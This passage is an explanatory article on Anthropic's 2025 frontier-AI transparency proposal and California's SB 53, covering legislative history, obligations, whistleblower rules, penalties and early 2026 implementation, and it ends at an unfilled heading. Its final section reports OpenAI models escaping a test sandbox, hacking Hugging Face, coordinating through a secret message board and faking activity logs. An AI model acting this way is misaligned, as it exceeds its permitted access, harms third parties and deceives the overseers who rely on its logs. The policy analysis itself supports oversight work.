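# Transparency requirements for frontier AI: Anthropic's 2025 framework and California's SB 53

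## What did Anthropic propose in 2025, and how did SB 53 become law?

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier models") to publish how they test those models and guard against severe harm. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. Lawmakers were concerned about extreme harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. SB 53 lets developers choose their own precautions, but the largest developers must publish theirs and follow them. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state.

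Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published a proposal for a similar law twelve weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The two overlap heavily, but the statute's history began before the proposal, with a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Both the proposal and the statute build on documents that AI companies were already writing. A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will assess and limit severe risks, including which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results should cause alarm, and what it will do then. A system card summarises the tests, results and safeguards for a particular model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two fit together. Anthropic's framework required a higher tier of safeguards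 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need that tier. In May, in the card for Claude Opus 4, it disclosed that it had added the safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

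No American law required any of this. *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (thehorseman, 2025) reports that Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft adopted similar ones. But a developer could stop publishing at any time, and companies sometimes fell behind on their own commitments, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. The quality of the disclosures also varied. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them.

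### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and it would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised its terms. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and adjusted the law's scope. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to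 train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general.

The bill passed the Senate 32–1 in May 2024 and the Assembly 48–15 that August (CalMatters, 2024). Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

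In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Senator Scott Wiener's premise. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". But he objected to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted legislation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that Wiener circulated.

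### The California Report

For that analysis, Newsom turned to three academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 public comments. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the final version on 17 June. The group took no position on any particular bill.

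Bommasani and colleagues argue that if a government regulates early, on thin evidence, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm may come first. They propose favouring rules that generate evidence, so that the state learns about the risk while it is still deciding how much to do. They cite tobacco companies, which suppressed research into smoking, and oil companies, which understood more about climate change from their internal work than they shared with the public. In both cases, the people with the best information had a commercial reason to keep it to themselves.

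The group says its comparison does not imply that AI companies share the cigarette makers' motives, and some commenters on the draft objected that AI developers already publish much more than cigarette makers ever did. But developers still know more about their models than outsiders, who mostly cannot test them before release. The group therefore adopted the motto "trust but verify," meaning that government should draw on developers' expertise and have independent ways to check their claims.

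The first recommendation is that developers disclose where their training data came from, how they manage risk, how they protect model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how they test models before release. The authors also want better information about how people use the models afterwards. They prefer disclosure to the public because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. They expect the cost to be modest, since companies already produce most of this information for themselves and lose little commercially by publishing what competitors already know.

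Developers can only disclose what they know, so Bommasani and colleagues also recommend outside assessment of risk. Thousands of independent researchers are willing to look for flaws, and they have more varied backgrounds than any company's staff and no commercial ties to the company. But many companies' terms of service forbid this testing, and researchers who try it risk a ban or a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for them, like the one that already protects people who test computer systems for security holes.

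The authors identify a gap in existing whistleblower protections, which mostly cover employees who report that their employer has broken the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may well have broken no law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The authors advise lawmakers to consider covering good-faith reports about risk more broadly, and leave open whether to include contractors.

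The last of the main recommendations is incident reporting, which aviation and medicine have long had. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms would start short and tightly defined, then widen with experience, since a loose definition can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. The paper acknowledges that even mandatory systems in other fields suffer from under-reporting, and that reports do little good unless an agency has the staff to read them.

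Bommasani and colleagues call transparency a means to accountability but say it is "often insufficient" without verification. They also discuss critics who fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal but change nothing. The historical cases are good evidence that companies can withhold important knowledge, but weaker evidence that publication alone would have changed what the companies did.

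### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its plan three weeks later, on 7 July. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents the plan as a stopgap that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt while industry, governments and academics work out agreed safety standards.

It would cover only the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers pick them out by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples it offered annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital expenditure, and it invited start-ups to comment on the numbers. (The revenue line in SB 53 ended up at $500 million.)

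Each covered developer would need a "Secure Development Framework", Anthropic's name for a safety framework, explaining how it assesses and mitigates unreasonable risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from "misaligned model autonomy", meaning a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would post the framework on its public website, with reasonable redactions, and certify its own compliance, which nobody outside the company would have to confirm. It would also publish a system card when it released a model and update the card after any substantial revision.

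In its tenet on whistleblowers, Anthropic asked lawmakers to make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework, rather than to create new protections. California already forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report violations of law, so the existing rules would protect an employee who exposed such a lie. That fills much of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had found, but an employee who believed that a model was dangerous would still have had no violation to report if the company had followed its framework and told the truth about it.

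Finally, Anthropic wanted the standards to begin as light, flexible requirements and become firmer as consensus on good practice emerged. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described transparency rules as a "light-touch" approach to policy. That seems fair compared with the working group's recommendations, since Anthropic's published tenets include no duty to report incidents and no outside assessment.

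### SB 53 grows

Wiener had introduced SB 53 six months earlier, on 7 January 2025. The early version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) still described it in June as a whistleblower bill. The Senate had passed that version on 28 May by 37 votes to none, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The text did not yet include compulsory safety disclosures, so the vote does not show what senators thought of them.

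Senator Scott Wiener's amendments adding the transparency provisions entered the record on July 8, and he announced them the next day. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he traced the provisions to the working group's recommendations and to voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. He also tied the bill to the US Senate's recent 99–1 vote against barring states from regulating AI. The amendments came one day after Anthropic's blog post, which is very little time to turn a post into legislative text. They also included incident reporting, which the working group had recommended and Anthropic's tenets lacked. Wiener and Anthropic more likely worked from the same materials than copied one from the other.

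### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic preferred disclosure to fixed safety standards mainly because testing methods "become outdated within months", so any tests written into a statute would soon be obsolete. Disclosure would also give policymakers evidence about whether they needed to go further. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, similarly saw the finished law as a source of "evidence-generating transparency measures"; Singer had been one of the two lead writers of the California Report. Anthropic also argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models grew more powerful.

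The argument about withdrawal seems the strongest of these, since nothing else held the companies to their promises. The argument about outdated tests works better against a statute full of technical detail than against a regulator that can revise its own rules, and by September Anthropic was asking for that too.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took a different position in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, his 11 August letter to Newsom. Without naming SB 53, he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones would probably ignore them, and that federal bodies could run tests that need national security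 expertise no state has. He also warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to the state's environmental review law.

The worry about duplication is reasonable, and SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accept equivalent federal rules for some purposes. But Lehane's version would have weakened the bill considerably, partly because a developer can sign a code without following it. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* also explains that companies in Europe disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish theirs. A developer that took the European route could therefore have satisfied California without making its safety plan public.

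In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They thought existing whistleblower law was sufficient because it ties protection to illegal acts and so draws a clear line. Bommasani and colleagues had identified that tie to illegal acts as the gap. The trade groups also feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries that developers would send to Cal OES, and they wanted developers to have 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

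Opponents' best argument against SB 53 cited the governor's own expert working group. The bill reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues, and the group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. Opponents quoted the group's report accurately but left out a passage in which the group accepts a revenue threshold as a suitable tool when the aim is to shield start-ups. SB 53 was meant to cover dangerous models and spare small companies, and no single threshold does both well.

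Other opponents feared that safety rules, whatever their purpose, would protect large firms by creating a barrier for small ones. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made a similar argument in a letter reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). It argued that extensive protocols would place "a heavy administrative burden" on start-ups and divert money from innovation. Anthropic's own position gives this suspicion some support, because the company said the bill would formalise what it and its main rivals already did, so complying would cost them little.

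The sponsors replied that SB 53 would place no burden on smaller companies. That slightly overstates it, because a small developer that trained a large enough model would still have to publish a short report and report any incidents to the state. By September, though, the bill required the full safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In its letter, the Chamber of Progress also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that is not in the final text, so part of its case seems to have been aimed at an earlier draft. The two industry objections also conflict, since covering small developers of risky models, as the trade groups implied the bill should, would add to the burden on the firms the Chamber of Progress wanted to spare.

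*Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws may violate the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden trade across their borders. It also reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality" and its restraint.

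Critics on the other side thought the bill was too restrained. The Assembly committee's staff were not campaigning against it, but their analysis for the 11 September hearing included points that supported this criticism. SB 53 sets no standards for what developers disclose and requires them only to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. The staff called its penalties much more lenient than those of SB 1047. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added yearly third-party audits from 2030, following the working group's advice on outside assessment, but later amendments removed them. The "verify" half of the motto then depended largely on whistleblowers, incident reports and readers of the published documents.

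Supporters answered that there had been almost no regulation to begin with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in Wiener's September release that sandwich shops faced more legal requirements than AI companies did. Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and regretted its veto, also sponsored the narrower bill. Backing it was a defensible choice for advocates who had already lost a stronger bill, but that choice does not answer the objection that a company can publish a vague framework and comply with it perfectly.

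### Endorsement, passage and signature

On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It said it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also made a new argument: a law would hold all developers to the same minimum, when they might otherwise feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill a "solid blueprint" for AI governance in a post on X quoted by Villpress.

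Anthropic also thought the bill had shortcomings. It said that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The request for more detail matters to Anthropic's July argument, because disclosure can inform later policy only if companies disclose enough to learn from.

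The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, a count that some accounts wrongly give to the Assembly. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the working group said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. One of them, Cuéllar, has since accepted a post as chief global affairs officer at Anthropic.

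## What does SB 53 require, and of whom?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, places a few light duties on anyone who trains a large enough AI model, and much heavier ones on developers that also have large revenues. Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen changes made since July to meet opponents' concerns.

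### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model receives rewards for good results) count towards the total, so a model can pass this threshold after its main training run.

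Take a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

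which is just below the threshold. If the company then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies. What the model can do makes no difference to the calculation.

The company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, if it intends to use that much computing power. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A parent company above that threshold therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

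The bill of 8 July had no revenue test. Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one at $100 million, citing the figure in Anthropic's proposal, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. Those amendments also gave some duties to frontier developers below the revenue line, which had none under the July version. The July version covered all of a large developer's foundation models unless the developer explained why some posed no material risk, but the final law covers only those above the computing threshold.

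That threshold is a rough guide to danger. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. SB 53 therefore requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the final version, the Legislature has to pass a new law to change the definition, which will probably be slower.

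### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

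- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

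The wording about human oversight excludes many cases. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a hack that causes $2 billion in damage. The July text would have covered this case because it included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text probably does not, because humans supervised the attack. Lawmakers also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count as one catastrophe. The July committee amendments did broaden the definition in one respect, by lowering the casualty figure from 100 people to 50.

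### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
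4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry all this out;
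10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to give notice beforehand, so a company could apparently relax a commitment, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

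The July draft was stricter. It would have required a developer to give a description "in specific detail" and to state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments and whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models under its control. From 2030, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but it chose the 2030 start date because few firms were yet able to audit AI developers.

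The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. It would also have identified any passage too unclear to judge compliance. Without that second check, the Attorney General has to enforce the company's promises as written, even where they are vague.

### Transparency reports and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

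A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card. The July version of the bill would have required the results themselves and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. Developers would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether those testers were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or disclosures. Under the final law, a developer can report that an outside group took part without saying how long the group had to test the model.

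"Deploying" a model means making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. But SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

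The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. Now Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. There is a reasonable security argument for this, since an assessment might describe weaknesses in a company's defences. But it leaves outside researchers without this information about models during the period when, as the committee's staff observed, the most serious risks may first emerge.

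### False statements and redactions

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. In September, lawmakers added an exception for statements that were both reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. An honest mistake in a risk estimate should therefore not break the law, as long as the company had a reasonable basis for the estimate.

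Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General could presumably seek that version in a lawsuit, though SB 53 does not require developers to hand it over on request.

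### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

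The September amendments narrowed this list considerably. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the July text would have required the developer to report it within 15 days, even if nobody was harmed. The final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Lawmakers also removed loss of control that damages only property, and they added the condition about increased risk to the fourth category. They dropped a July committee amendment that would have made developers report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought the high bar for reporting would reduce the burden on companies but might leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms.

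A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident. An event that has not yet harmed anyone would usually have to qualify under the fourth.

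The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports later, which addresses trade groups' complaint that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only the reports from developers. If federal incident-reporting rules are at least as strict, Cal OES can let developers follow those instead. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53.

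Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may have few incidents to report, because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow. The Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) put the agency's running costs for these duties at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year.

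### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for certain disclosures or use contracts or policies to prevent such disclosures. The chapter protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists.

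The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights.

Large frontier developers must also set up an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The developer must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused.

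An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

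The July version of the bill protected employees generally, along with corporate officers and the contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would invite unfair use. Wiener's office would not say who took part in the late negotiations.

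The San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect hardly anyone. It reported that employees are generally protected only after someone has been hurt, unless they can predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove what a risk would lead to.

The criticism about timing seems mistaken, because a covered employee can report a danger before anything happens and needs reasonable cause rather than proof. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, but it helps determine which employees the chapter covers, not what they can report. Rosenberg is right about scale, however. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so someone who fears that a model could kill ten people would not meet the test for danger.

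The complaint about who qualifies is stronger, but it leaves out California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 expressly preserves that law for workers who are not covered employees.

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether every model can help with bioweapons, then skips the tests before a release. A member of its safety team can report this under SB 53. A product engineer with no safety role can report it under section 1102.5, because breaking the framework is now a violation of law. If the company ran the tests and followed its framework, but the engineer still thought the model was dangerous, neither provision would clearly protect the engineer, though SB 53 would protect a safety employee with the same evidence.

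So the law does protect staff, but only narrowly, and for most of them the protection depends on the framework containing promises that a company can break. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that removing contractors from the bill left red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find flaws) and auditors without the new protections, even though they may be among the first to find a serious problem. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover any safety hazard, which makes it hard to argue that broader protection would be unworkable.

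### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for violations of the transparency rules. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Penalties for several violations could add up, but these companies will probably worry more about bad publicity than the fines.

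Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under this chapter, even if they lie about catastrophic risk or fail to report an incident. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can still sue them.

The final version of SB 53 caps the penalty for any violation at $1 million and has no grace period. This makes it gentler on the worst offenders than the July version, but potentially harsher on careless ones. The July version reserved a maximum penalty of $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and the first such violation carried a maximum of $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as filing a document late, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender who fixed the problem within 30 days paid nothing.

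### CalCompute

SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that was in the bill's first version. A consortium of 14 members, appointed by the state's Secretary of Government Operations and by legislative leaders, would work out the cluster's cost, governance and rules for use. The cluster would preferably be housed at the University of California. The Government Operations Agency would send the plan to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. None of this takes effect until the Legislature funds it. The agency estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million.

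The state does not seem to have funded CalCompute. In April 2026, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) included an SB 53 item for the Department of Technology but nothing for CalCompute under the Government Operations Agency. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which was lobbying for the funds and nominating candidates, said the state could not form the consortium without the money. Daniel Romo, who directs the group now doing the work, told StateScoop in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) that a budget review in May had left the initiative out. His independent group then formed its own consortium with the agency's blessing.

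The group includes researchers from seven California universities. It is mapping California's existing computing resources, who needs more, and which workforce programmes could benefit, and it expects to publish a report by 1 January 2027. This work covers part of what the statute requires, but the group is a volunteer substitute for the official consortium. The cluster does not exist. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency recommended building it, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced models. According to StateScoop, the agency suggested paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organisations.

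### Anthropic's proposal and the statute

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2025 proposal most closely in what developers must publish. It goes further in what they must report to the government and in its whistleblower protections.

| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest only; suggested lines of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
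| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms; misaligned autonomy | Similar, plus cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight |
| Safety framework | Publish it and certify compliance | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; no certification |
| Disclosure for each model | System card, updated after substantial revisions | Transparency report, which can be a system card |
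| Internal use | No separate report | Confidential summaries to Cal OES, normally every three months |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days; alert authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| False statements | No lying about compliance with the framework | Also covers statements about catastrophic risk; good-faith exception |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law | Existing law, plus new rights for covered employees |
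| Third-party audits | None | None |

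## What happened once the law took effect in 2026?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company during a test, and Cal OES later said the law did not require a report. State officials, lawmakers and some AI companies have since called for stronger rules, several of which resemble what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Frameworks and the reporting portal

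In December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its safety framework under SB 53. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It describes how Anthropic rates a model's dangerous capabilities in tiers, mitigates risks, protects model weights, and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document about what it considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements.

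Because of this split, Anthropic can face a civil penalty for breaking a commitment in its compliance framework, but probably not for breaking one that appears only in its voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply if the company misdescribed what it was doing. Any developer could use the same arrangement to keep the Attorney General from enforcing its more ambitious promises.

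Anthropic wrote that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but developers can still abandon them openly if they publish a justification. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds.

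Cal OES set up an online portal for reports. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, developers and members of the public can use the portal to report incidents, and developers can also submit their summaries of risk from internal use. These submissions are confidential, and the agency's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports arrived in 2026.

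Legislators seem to have been in much the same position. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her remark is not evidence that anyone broke the law, but it is a little surprising that she could not say more, since SB 53 allows Cal OES to share incident reports with the Legislature.

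### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attack came from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own work. Hugging Face later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

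Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 AI agents (models working on a task with little human direction) found a message board that other agents were using to communicate in secret, and around 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

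OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the models did than of what OpenAI knew or should have done.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

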